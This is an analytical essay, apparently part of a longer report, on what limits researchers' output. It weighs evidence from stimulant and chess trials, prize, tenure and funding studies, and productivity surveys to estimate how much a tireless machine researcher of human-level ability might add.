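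The drugs also appeared to reverse people's rankings. Those who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on a drug, and vice versa. If this is real, stimulants might harm the best researchers. But methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine tended to have opposite effects on the same people, which is odd because the two drugs act in similar ways. With 40 participants, some of this pattern may be chance.

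Participants also took several standard cognitive tests, and a drug's effects on those tests did not predict its effects on packing. It is therefore risky to infer a drug's effect on research from the effect sizes in the tables.

### Chess

Chess players draw on years of knowledge, so they resemble researchers more than people solving a new puzzle do. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) tested 39 male players on modafinil (two 200 mg doses), methylphenidate (two 20 mg doses), caffeine (two 200 mg doses) and a placebo, on different days. With each treatment, the players played twenty 15-minute games against a computer program set to their own strength.

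Modafinil, methylphenidate and caffeine all made the players think longer, so they lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, no drug improved their results. When Franke and colleagues excluded the 183 games lost on time, players scored higher with modafinil and methylphenidate than with the placebo. ECNP's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) puts the gain at about 0.05 points per game, similar to always having the white pieces. Against an equal opponent, that corresponds to about 35 points on the Elo rating scale. Caffeine's benefit was smaller and not statistically significant.

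Leaving out games lost on time probably overestimates the drugs' benefit. Players tend to run out of time in difficult games, many of which they would have lost anyway, and the drugs caused more of these games to be excluded. But the result for all games probably underestimates the drugs' value for research, because researchers rarely have to finish within 15 minutes. Even so, a researcher who makes slightly better decisions but takes longer over each one may get no more done in a week.

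Spending more time on a problem doesn't always help. In the packing trial, participants had time to spare and used more of it when they took the drugs, but their answers were no better.

### Attention or drive

Brain scans suggest that stimulants mainly increase drive. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a prescription stimulant that morning. It measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while the children rested.

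In children who had taken a stimulant, the largest differences were in brain regions that control movement and reflect how awake a person is, followed by regions involved in expecting a reward and deciding whether to continue with a task. The networks that direct attention showed no significant difference, although the sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting one. Scans of five healthy adults with and without methylphenidate showed the same main changes. The pattern in children who had taken a stimulant resembled the pattern in children who slept longer.

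The children's grades are consistent with this. Among children who slept enough and didn't have ADHD, those who took a stimulant got no better grades or test scores than those who didn't, though they reacted about a tenth of a second faster on one task. Among children who slept too little, those who took a stimulant had grades as good as those of well-rested children. Doctors and parents decided who took the drugs, so other differences between the children may partly explain these results.

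Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make people persist by making dull tasks seem more worthwhile. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes research in which methylphenidate made monotonous tasks such as maths exercises more interesting to students. Interested people presumably drift off less, which could explain why methylphenidate improves sustained attention on boring tests. On this theory, the drug raises *f* by raising motivation, so it would help a researcher more with checking references than with a problem that already fascinates them.

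### People with ADHD

People who have trouble concentrating gain more from stimulants than other people do, but their work improves less than their symptoms. In the study by Kay and colleagues, children with ADHD who took a stimulant had better grades and test scores than those who didn't. *Dynamic modeling in neurocognitive frameworks of childhood ADHD* cites a meta-analysis that found that medication helped in many parts of daily life, including school performance.

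Experiments give more modest results. Bowman and colleagues describe the benefits at school and work as mild, citing a 2019 meta-analysis by Kortekaas-Rijlaarsdam and others. In that meta-analysis, children with ADHD completed 7.8% more maths when taking methylphenidate, and their accuracy rose by 3.0%.

In a 2022 trial, William Pelham and colleagues taught 173 children with ADHD new material in a summer programme, giving each child methylphenidate for one unit and a placebo for another. On the drug, the children completed over a third more arithmetic problems per minute and behaved much better, but they learned no more of the material. More drive and focus seem to have helped with work they already knew how to do. A researcher with ADHD might similarly write up results faster without understanding them any better, but there is little evidence about how treatment affects research or other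 highly skilled work.

### Paul Erdős's month without amphetamines

The mathematician Paul Erdős is the usual example of a researcher whose output depended on stimulants. According to Paul Hoffman's 1998 biography, *The Man Who Loved Only Numbers*, Erdős regularly took amphetamines or methylphenidate after his mother died in 1971, drank a great deal of coffee, and worked up to 19 hours a day. In 1979 his friend Ronald Graham bet him $500 that he couldn't stop taking the drugs for a month. Erdős won the bet but complained that he had stared at blank paper without ideas and got nothing done. He then started taking the drugs again.

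The story shows that Erdős believed he needed stimulants, but it is poor evidence that they made him productive. Someone who suddenly stops taking amphetamines after years of use often feels tired and low, so Erdős was comparing his work on the drugs with his work during withdrawal. He also knew he had stopped and had a reason to justify starting again. He had done much of his most famous work before 1971, including his part in an elementary proof of the prime number theorem in the late 1940s.

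### From drugs to machines

At face value, the trials suggest that more drive adds little to a rested person's hourly output. If the standard deviation of people's hourly output were half the average, an effect size of 0.2 would mean about 10% more output. At the middle values of *f*, *q* and *b*, perfect focus and rest together would add about a third to output. No drug provides perfect focus and rest, so the two figures don't conflict.

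The trials are also weaker evidence than they seem about a tireless machine with human-level ability, because most of them test people who are already close to their best. The volunteers are rested, a researcher is waiting for the results, and there is no email to check. The machine's advantage depends on how far a person's ordinary working hour falls below their best hour. A drug that does nothing for a volunteer's best hour could still help the same person late in the afternoon after a bad night's sleep.

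Stimulants seem to help more when people are tired. According to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, modafinil improves vigilance, memory and executive functions (such as planning and self-control) much more in people who are short of sleep than in rested people. *Sleep deprivation*, another review, describes an experiment in which 400 mg of the drug reduced the loss of working memory after 36 hours awake. However, repeated doses may not prevent a decline over longer periods and can make people overconfident. These results are more useful than the trials on rested people for estimating what a machine gains by never tiring, but few researchers do much of their work after 36 hours awake.

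A drug's side effects may also mask its benefits. Extra dopamine seems to help only up to a point, so a dose that makes someone keener to work may also make their search for a solution less orderly. Other methods of enhancement can have similar drawbacks. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which weak electric currents to one area of the brain helped people learn numbers but made it harder for them to use that knowledge automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect. A machine built to persist wouldn't have these particular problems, so the drug trials may understate what sustained drive would achieve.

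The trials are also far too short to show how a drug would affect a year of research. *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), the registration of a trial with the same drugs and doses as the packing study, planned 60 to 90 minutes of testing per session. Over a year, people might become used to a drug or sleep worse because of it. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement* lists insomnia among modafinil's side effects. But a small increase in persistence could matter more over a year than in an hour, if it stopped a researcher from abandoning a difficult project that would eventually have worked. Nobody has randomly assigned researchers to a stimulant or a placebo for a year and compared what they produced.

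For these reasons, the drug trials don't justify changing the ranges for *f* and *q*, but they are evidence against the idea that more motivation could make people think much better in their best hours.

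## Motivation to do research

A biologist may fail to solve an important problem because she chose to work on something else, because she worked on it half-heartedly, or because she gave up a year too early. These reasons correspond to three parts of motivation: *direction* (which problem someone works on), *intensity* (how hard they work on it) and *persistence* (how long they keep working on it).

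The output formula already covers the intensity of motivation, but not its direction. Persistence matters because many projects produce nothing until they are finished. A mathematician who abandons three proofs, each two-thirds complete, has done the work of two proofs and published none. The meta-analysis found that ability and motivation predict performance about equally well in ordinary jobs, but it doesn't show which part of motivation matters in research.

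### Motives and patents

Industrial scientists who care most about intellectual challenge apply for more patents, and longer hours explain almost none of the difference. Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, analysed survey answers from 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who did research and development for American companies. In 2001, the respondents rated how important seven job features were to them, on a scale from 1 to 4. In 2003, they reported how many patent applications had named them as an inventor in the previous five years. They averaged 3.7 applications, and 40% had none.

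People who rated challenge and independence one standard deviation higher had 19% more applications, and those who rated salary one standard deviation higher had 16% more. People who wanted more responsibility or valued job security had fewer, though the link with job security was clear only among those doing research rather than development.

Longer hours don't seem to explain why more motivated people patented more. When Sauermann and Cohen held weekly hours constant, the link between patenting and valuing challenge and independence kept about 98% of its size, and the link with salary didn't shrink at all. Motives were only weakly related to hours, with people who rated challenge a full point higher working about 1.2 hours more a week. *Motivated to Innovate*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an earlier version of the analysis, with over 11,000 people, in which those who valued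 challenge also had more patents for the same effort.

The difference must therefore come from what people do with their hours, or from something the survey didn't fully capture, such as ability, which it measured only by the ranking of their doctoral programme. In R&D World's *Want Innovation?*, Sauermann suggests that people who want a challenge may choose more promising projects or be more curious. The survey can't separate the first explanation, which concerns the direction of their effort, from the second, which mostly concerns its intensity.

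Success may also have caused the motives, since some of the patent applications were filed before people rated their motives. A chemist with several patents might well come to enjoy hard problems. But 77% of people gave challenge the same rating in both years, and those with more patents were no more likely to raise their rating.

Even if the motives caused the patents, there isn't much room for improvement on this scale. The average rating was already 3.75 for challenge and 3.56 for independence. Raising the average person to 4 on both would increase patent applications by about 14%. A machine could be more motivated than someone who ticks "very important", but the survey can't show how much the extra motivation would increase patent applications.

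Hours themselves were strongly linked to patents. People who worked around 59 hours a week applied for the most, 87% more than those who worked 40. That implies a return to hours, *b*, of about 1.6, far above the range of 0.4 to 0.9. One explanation is that some duties take the same time however long people work. If meetings and paperwork take 20 hours of everyone's week, the longer week nearly doubles research time, from 20 hours to 39, and *b* falls to about 0.9. Another is that people tend to stay late when a project is going well.

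### After a Fields Medal

Mathematicians who win the Fields Medal lose one reason to work hard, because nobody wins it twice. The medal is the most prestigious award in mathematics and goes to between two and four mathematicians every four years, none of them much over 40. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 medallists with 43 "contenders", who had won other major prizes and whose early work was also highly cited.

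The medallists and the contenders both published three to four papers a year until the medal, or until the contenders' last chance to win it. After that, the contenders' output barely changed, while the medallists published about 24% less than the comparison with the contenders would predict. Some contenders were included because they had won the Abel or Wolf Prize. These prizes often come late in a career, so including their winners might have skewed the contender group towards people who stayed productive, but the results were similar without them.

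Much of the fall came from medallists changing subject. Before the medal year, about 5% of papers by both contenders and medallists were in fields not closely related to those where they had made their names. Afterwards, the share rose to 10% for contenders and 25% for medallists. David Mumford, for example, moved from algebraic geometry to the mathematics of vision.

Borjas and Doran estimated that these moves took up about 12% of the medallists' time, which is half of the 24% fall. A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to produce, and the medal led to about 0.6 more such papers a year (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12).

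The other half could be reduced effort. Borjas and Doran suggest that medallists take more leisure because the medal brings better jobs and other opportunities, but they had no data on how medallists spent their time. Famous mathematicians also get more invitations to give lectures and sit on committees, which would leave less time for research even if they were just as keen. Reduced effort therefore probably explains less than 12% of the medallists' output. Ordinary researchers might slow down more, because most Fields medallists love mathematics for its own sake.

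### After tenure

Getting tenure removes a stronger incentive than winning a medal does, because professors who are denied tenure usually lose their jobs. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, and counted each person's papers in the five years before and after tenure.

Publication rates rose steeply until about the year before tenure. Rates then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, where most people published more per year after tenure than before, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, where most people published less.

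Laboratory scientists may keep publishing because their students and postdocs do much of the work. A biologist who loses interest still has a grant to renew and a team that needs papers to find jobs. Fields without laboratories are therefore a better guide to individual motivation. But professors also take on more administration around the time they get tenure, so lost research time probably explains some of the decline in those fields.

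The change in research direction was more widespread. About two-thirds of professors started at least one new topic within five years of getting tenure, though almost all also continued an old one. Papers on old topics became less frequent in every discipline, so the laboratory fields kept up their output by adding papers on new topics. Papers also became more novel, meaning they cited more unusual combinations of earlier work.

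### Fewer papers can mean bigger risks

A professor who switches from projects that succeed four times in five to projects that succeed one time in five will publish a quarter as many papers while working just as hard. Counting papers is therefore not enough to distinguish risk-taking from idleness. Citations and topics help, because an idle professor should publish fewer papers of the usual kind, while one who takes risks should move to new topics and have more failures, along with more major successes if the risks are worth taking.

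One group of scientists shows roughly this pattern. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of biologists. The first were investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that supports them for five years at a time and lets them change projects freely. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of money. The second were winners of early-career prizes who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project for three to five years, and scientists whose project fails may not get another grant.

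The table compares what happened after each event:

| | Fields Medal | Tenure | Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 24% fewer | Steady in laboratory fields, fewer in others | 39% more |
| Highly cited papers | Fewer | Fewer | About twice as many in the top 1% |
| Poorly cited papers | More | Not measured | About a third more |
| New topics | More | More | More |

The Hughes investigators published more of the most highly cited papers than the comparison group, but also more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment, as one would expect from people taking worthwhile risks. Their output pulled ahead of the comparison group's only after four or five years. A scientist on a three-year grant would have had to apply for renewal before then.

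But the investigators' total output also rose, which risk-taking alone wouldn't explain. The institute gives them a lot of money, and Azoulay and colleagues note that the investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The institute also picks people who are already doing exceptionally well. To adjust for this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators, but a selection panel may see promise that publication records don't show. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and doubts that the model would work as well for scientists outside this elite.

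The chance that a medallist's papers in a given year would rank in the top 0.5% for citations fell by about 16 percentage points relative to the contenders. Tenured professors had fewer papers in the top 5% of their field by citations, and their most cited paper tended to come before tenure. If medallists and tenured professors were taking bigger risks, those risks mostly hadn't led to highly cited papers.

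There are three reasons not to conclude that their work got worse. Borjas and Doran's citation counts cover only a limited set of mathematics journals, so they would miss much of the influence of a mathematician who moved into biology. Readers can also take longer to discover unusual work than the few years the tenure study allowed. And universities tend to give tenure to people who have just written a highly cited paper, so their next few years would look worse on average even if nobody changed how they worked.

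In the tenure study, new topics seem to have been a sensible choice, since papers on them after tenure were more likely to be highly cited than papers that continued old topics. The old topics may have been running out of good questions. If so, professors who stayed with them would have achieved less, even though they would have looked more diligent.

### Who chooses the direction

Researchers often work on safe problems because their funders prefer them. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) analysed 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a project departed from the scientist's earlier work and whether its results were unusually good or bad. On each measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. Some of this penalty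 may be deserved, because a funder ought to drop projects that fail. But the risky grants that were renewed led to more citations in patents than the safe ones.

Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a programme that made quick funding decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the survey, 78% said they would change their research substantially if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them. The economist Richard Carson and colleagues asked active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals, and found that the researchers, unlike funding agencies, favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about.

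In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in the geneticist Mario Capecchi's grant application but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. He later wrote that his funding would have ended if he had failed to get good results in time. His success doesn't show that ignoring reviewers is usually wise, because we don't hear about the scientists who took similar risks and failed.

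What established researchers choose to work on probably limits their output more than how hard they work. Motives were associated with more patents at the same number of hours worked, and about half of the medallists' decline came from what they chose to study. There is less evidence on persistence, because projects abandoned too early usually leave no paper to count.

A par-human system would judge which problems to work on only as well as the researcher it matches, and someone else would decide whether it may use that judgment. The system has no career to protect, but if a cautious panel controls its budget, it will do the same safe projects for more hours a week. It would be easier to redirect than a scientist, though. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, argues that changing what scientists study over the long term may take more money than funders expect. An obedient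 machine would switch without extra funding, which helps only if the new direction is a good one.

### Useful work that nobody wants to do

Some work is valuable but so dull or thankless that researchers avoid it. They usually start something new rather than repeat one another's experiments, check old proofs and data, or write instructions for using their code. In 2012, Makel, Plucker and Hegarty estimated that only about 1% of papers in leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications.

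The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported its results in 2021, shows how neglected documentation can hinder other research. Its researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough to repeat it without asking the authors, and some authors didn't help. The team repeated only 50 of the 193.

This is probably where a willing worker of ordinary ability would add most. People do so little of this work that the best opportunities are still available, whereas a thousand extra hours on a popular problem may only duplicate what others are doing. The work also often benefits someone other than the person who does it. A student may spend three months working out how a predecessor's program runs because the predecessor didn't spend a week writing notes. The predecessor had little to gain from that week, but a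 machine that works for the whole laboratory could write the notes without needing credit.

Replication faces obstacles besides boredom. Journals prefer new findings, a replication can cost as much as the original experiment, and a colleague whose result fails to replicate may take offence. A machine that can do tedious work removes none of these obstacles, so whoever runs it would still have to value the work enough to pay for it. Finding a subtle error in a proof takes ability as well as patience. Forecasters who measure output in papers will miss much of the benefit of using machines for tedious work, because good documentation mostly makes other people's papers quicker to write.

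### AI assistance and human persistence

The human researchers in this comparison may be changing as they come to rely on AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and others worked alone. The experimenters then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which participants could skip without penalty.

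| Experiment | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, who could pass by asking it for the answers, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available, and its difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. In the third, the difference was statistically significant.

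In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the type of use may not have caused the difference.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants got the same pay whether or not they tried. A researcher who has spent years on a problem has much stronger reasons to continue. Still, if regular use of AI makes researchers give up sooner when working alone, studies from before these tools existed will overstate how persistent they are now. A machine would then have a larger advantage over a researcher working alone. But many researchers now keep the AI open while they work, and these experiments didn't test how long people persist with its help.

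## What sets exceptional researchers apart

A small minority of researchers write a large share of all papers. *The European research elite* (Kwiek, 2015) analysed a survey of 17,211 academics in 11 European countries. Among the 13,908 who did research, roughly the most productive tenth wrote 45.9% of the journal articles. They averaged about 21 articles each over three years, compared with about three for everyone else.

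Kwiek describes three explanations from the sociology of science. According to the "sacred spark" theory, scientists differ from the start in their ability and their drive to do research. Under the theory of cumulative advantage, early success brings money, students and reputation, which make later success easier. According to the third theory, researchers put in less effort when the rewards for it shrink, as some Fields medallists seem to do.

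The sacred spark theory combines devotion and ability, which matter very differently for a tireless machine. A machine of ordinary ability that never lost interest might match the best researchers if they are mainly more devoted than others, but probably not if they are mainly more able. If they mainly have more money and help, the machine would need those too.

### Small advantages that multiply

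In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley counted the publications of scientists at American laboratories. Some published at least fifty times as fast as others. To explain this, Shockley listed eight things that a scientist has to do to publish a paper:

- think of a good problem
- work on it
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write it up
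- write well enough
- learn from criticism
- find the determination to submit the paper
- persist with the changes that the journal asks for

If output is the product of these eight factors, a scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each will publish 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. An advantage of 63% in each would give a fiftyfold difference.

Some of these factors are matters of skill or judgment, while determination and persistence are matters of motivation. Working on the problem takes both skill and motivation. If it is counted with determination and persistence, three of the eight factors depend on motivation. A scientist with a 50% advantage in only those three would publish 1.5^3, or about 3.4, times as much as an equally able colleague. The same advantage in only the other five would multiply output by about 7.6.

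But the number of factors is arbitrary. The physicist Zener (1968) fitted Shockley's data with only three. Many different combinations of ability, drive and luck produce the same skewed distribution, so its shape can't show how much each contributes.

The figure of 26 also requires one person to be ahead in all eight factors. Suppose one scientist in ten is at least 50% better than the typical scientist at any given factor, and the factors are unrelated. Then only one in a hundred million would be that far ahead in all eight. If each factor's logarithm also follows a bell curve, a scientist at the 90th percentile of output would produce about three times as much as the median scientist, and about ten times as much as one at the 10th percentile. For larger gaps, scientists would have to differ more in each factor, or the factors would have to be correlated. Cumulative advantage could link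 them, since a scientist who chooses good problems attracts students who help with the other factors.

### What professors would pay for time and money

Bertolotti and colleagues estimated, without counting papers, how much professors differ in productivity. They surveyed professors about four hypothetical five-year deals: $250,000 more in research funding, $1 million more, no administrative duties, or 20 extra hours of administrative duties a month. Professors stated the lowest salary at which they would accept each deal. The median professor would give up about 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

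Professors who would pay more for the same grant presumably expect to get more research out of it. The model adjusts for their salary, funding, working hours and, roughly, their tastes to estimate *α*, each professor's productivity with a given amount of time and money.

Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, the ratio was about 29 after adjusting for characteristics such as rank. Comparable ratios among manufacturing firms are usually between 1.5 and 5. Differences in productivity accounted for 46% of the variance in the logarithm of output, or 80% without adjusting for how productivity relates to time, money and the professor's dependence on funding.

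The answers reflect beliefs, so the spread would look wider than it is if some professors were overconfident and others modest. Bertolotti and colleagues call their estimates of the spread "plausible upper bounds".

The ratio also depends on the units used for funding, because the model lets funding affect each professor's output to a different degree. Counting funding in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would multiply *α* by about 4 for a professor whose exponent on funding is 0.2 but by about 63 for one whose exponent is 0.6, even though neither had become more productive. The ratios of 52 and 29 are therefore rough, though field-adjusted citations in the same sample give a similar ratio of 56.

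Even an exact *α* would reflect more than ability. Bertolotti and colleagues note that they can't separate a researcher's fixed capability from advantages accumulated over a career. Their measure also includes focus, because it counts all the research hours that professors report, even if they spend some of that time thinking about other things.

But focus and rest probably explain only a small part of the gap. Assuming a return to hours of 0.9, a professor at the top of the plausible ranges for time on task (0.9) and the quality of an hour (0.95) would produce 1.9 times as much from the same working week as one at the bottom (0.6 and 0.7). To produce 29 times as much through focus and rest alone, one professor would need about 42 times as many focused hours as the other.

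Drive could still explain more than this, since it also affects which problems people choose and whether they finish them. Those differences would show up in *α* too.

### Mathematical talent in the teens

Measuring talent before a career begins avoids confusing it with the advantages that success brings. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Competitors in this contest for school students try six problems, worth 42 points in total.

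Among competitors from the same country and the same year's contest, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations by 2015. A competitor who scored one standard deviation (11 points) higher could therefore expect about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later success.

The differences were much larger for the highest achievements. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten top-ranked mathematics departments. That figure is imprecise, because only about ten of the competitors won a Fields Medal. But it suggests, as Agarwal and Gaule conclude, that talent matters more for exceptional mathematics than for routine papers. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang argue in a follow-up, *Finding Young Einsteins*, that Olympiads are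 a powerful way to spot future innovators early.

Higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians, which explains some of the link between scores and publications. Only about 22% of competitors earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point scored raised the chance by one percentage point. But medallists also published more than other people with mathematics doctorates, so career choice doesn't explain the whole link.

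Olympiad scores, too, reflect motivation as well as ability. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean teenagers' capacity to solve problems, whether innate or acquired through practice. Teenagers who practise for several hours a day are unusually motivated, and that motivation may last into their careers.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, started by the psychologist Julian Stanley in 1971, has followed thousands of Americans who, at about 13, did very well on a test meant for university applicants. In 2008, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported that participants with higher mathematics scores at that age went on to produce more patents and scientific publications, even among those with the same level of degree. More ability therefore seems to help even among people already in the top 1%.

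The gifted people in the study also differed widely in how much they wanted to work. In 2006, Lubinski and Benbow reported that some participants in their thirties would be willing to work less than 40 hours a week in their ideal job, and others well over 60. If other duties take 20 hours, someone who works 60 hours a week has twice the research time of someone who works 40, and would produce 1.3 to 1.9 times as much. Willingness to work could therefore make a substantial difference between equally gifted people, though nowhere near a fiftyfold one.

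### Interviews with devoted scientists

Eminent scientists often put their success down to hard work. For *The Making of a Scientist* (1952), the psychologist Anne Roe interviewed 64 eminent American biologists, physicists and social scientists. Their strongest common trait was absorption in their work. Many had worked evenings and weekends for years because they preferred it to anything else. Most also did very well on the difficult reasoning tests Roe gave them, though their scores varied widely. Because most of these scientists had a great deal of both devotion and ability, her interviews don't show that devotion can replace ability.

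In *The scientists who publish a paper every five days*, Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2018) found over 9,000 authors who had published more than 72 papers in a single year between 2000 and 2016. About 86% were physicists, many of them on teams that can list a thousand or more members on every paper. Excluding physicists and names that the database might have confused left 265 authors.

Ioannidis and colleagues asked them how they had done it. The 81 who replied mentioned hard work, love of research and sleeping only a few hours a night, but also large teams, many young researchers to supervise, and plenty of data and money.

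Authorship rules seem to explain a good deal of hyperprolific authors' output. A widely used standard in medicine requires authors to contribute to the research, help with the writing, approve the final version and take responsibility for the contents. Of 27 hyperprolific authors who answered questions about this standard, 19 said they had not met at least one of its requirements in more than a quarter of their papers. Across all 265 hyperprolific authors, only 7.1% of author positions were first author, which in many fields goes to the person who did most of the work. Still, 16 of the 27 said they had contributed more than any other author to at least 25 papers in 2016, or about one every two weeks.

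The timing of hyperprolific authors' output also suggests that it comes from their position rather than their drive. Some cardiologists published 10 to 80 times as many papers in their peak year as they had averaged between the ages of 35 and 42. Their output often jumped when they became directors or department heads and fell sharply when a successor took over, and a promotion doesn't change someone's ability or love of research that much. The number of hyperprolific authors also grew about 20-fold between 2001 and 2014, while the total number of authors grew 2.5-fold.

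Studies of successful people also can't show how many equally devoted people failed. Suppose that 90% of eminent scientists are devoted to their work. If 90% of obscure scientists are too, devotion makes no difference. If only 30% are, devoted scientists are about 21 times as likely as others to become eminent. Roe's interviews and the hyperprolific authors' replies fit both cases equally well. If success requires many factors at once, as Shockley thought, the people at the top will tend to have more of every factor, including the less important ones.

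In Kwiek's survey, the most productive academics worked an average of 6.2 hours a week more than other researchers. The gap was 2.2 hours in Italy and 10.2 in Germany. If the other researchers did 18.5 hours of research a week, as American professors do, and the top group spent all of their extra time on research, the top group would have a third more research time. If output rises 0.9% for each 1% increase in research time, that would raise their output by about 30%, but they wrote more than six times as many articles. They may also have moved time from teaching to research, but at that rate even doubling their research time would have less than doubled their output.

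### Money and helpers

Doctoral students and postdocs do part of the work that looks like individual brilliance. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) combines employment, publication and survey records for 78,802 professors at 262 American universities. In fields where research groups publish together, professors at more prestigious universities led larger groups and wrote more papers.

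But the number of papers professors wrote without group members did not increase much with prestige, and neither did the output of the group members. If elite professors wrote more papers mainly because they were more able, we would expect them to write more papers without group members too.

*Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes another comparison by the same team, of 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. The team matched professors who moved to places with more students and postdocs to similar professors who moved to places with fewer. The results again suggested that professors at elite universities were more productive because of the extra labour, rather than talent.

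But universities choose whom to hire, so researchers who moved to better-staffed universities may already have been doing more promising work. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, conclude that elite universities pay more because they hire the most valued professors. A competitive job market can also turn small differences in ability into large differences in circumstances, because the people who get the jobs also get the laboratories and students. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows in a simulation that when only the very best candidates get jobs, graduates of prestigious universities can be several times as likely as others to get one, even if they are only slightly more productive on average.

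Institutional prestige explains little of the difference in how many papers researchers write. According to *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, researchers at elite institutions published an average of 21.8 papers in the first 15 years of their careers, compared with 20.1 for those elsewhere. That 8.5% gap is much smaller than the differences between individuals. The gap in citations was 62%.

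*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that professors in America who had trained abroad published 1.13 more papers a year than their American-trained colleagues. Among professors at the same institution, in the same field and at the same rank, they still published 0.89 more, but their lead in papers among the most cited 1% almost disappeared. The number of papers professors publish therefore seems to depend more on the person, and the papers' influence more on the institution. Good universities may help people write influential papers, or they may simply hire those who already do.

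The number of helpers each researcher has also varies a great deal within a university, which comparisons between universities miss. A department head may have thirty postdocs while a new lecturer on the same corridor has none. *Research groups* finds diminishing returns to group size, so doubling the staff less than doubles the papers.

A lack of funding seems to hold productive researchers back more than teaching and administration do. In the model by Bertolotti and colleagues, giving research funding to the professors who would use it best raised total output by about 150%. Redistributing only teaching and administration raised it by roughly 1%. Both figures share the weaknesses of the productivity estimates behind them and are probably upper limits.

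Circumstances also affect who gets to do research. Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad competitors from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than competitors from high-income countries with the same scores. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. Worse universities and a greater need for well-paid work could explain these gaps, although competitors from poorer countries may also have been less interested in mathematics for its own sake.

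### How far effort could explain the gap

The evidence on hours and focus puts a rough limit on how much of the difference between professors comes from effort. Suppose one professor does 28 hours of research a week and is at the top of the plausible ranges for focus and rest, while another does 9 hours and is at the bottom. The first has about 6.3 times as many focused hours and, with a return to hours between 0.4 and 0.9, would produce 2.1 to 5.3 times as much.

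That is a large advantage, but field-adjusted citations differ 56-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which would leave an 11- to 27-fold gap to explain. Ability is probably a large part of it, especially at the very top, but so are money, helpers and luck. Choosing better problems and persisting with them also contribute, and both depend partly on motivation. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap each cause explains.

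None of this shows that effort has little headroom, which is a separate question from how much of the difference between people it explains.

### On a par with whom?

A machine's output depends heavily on which researcher it matches. If the return to hours is the same for everyone, the 2.4- to 7.2-fold gain from working all week applies whichever professor the machine matches. If productivity differs 29-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and its logarithm follows a bell curve, the 90th-percentile professor would produce about 5.4 times as much as the median one from the same time and money.

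A machine that matched the median professor could therefore produce about as much as an exceptional professor just by working longer, but one that matched the 10th-percentile professor would produce at most a quarter of the exceptional professor's output.

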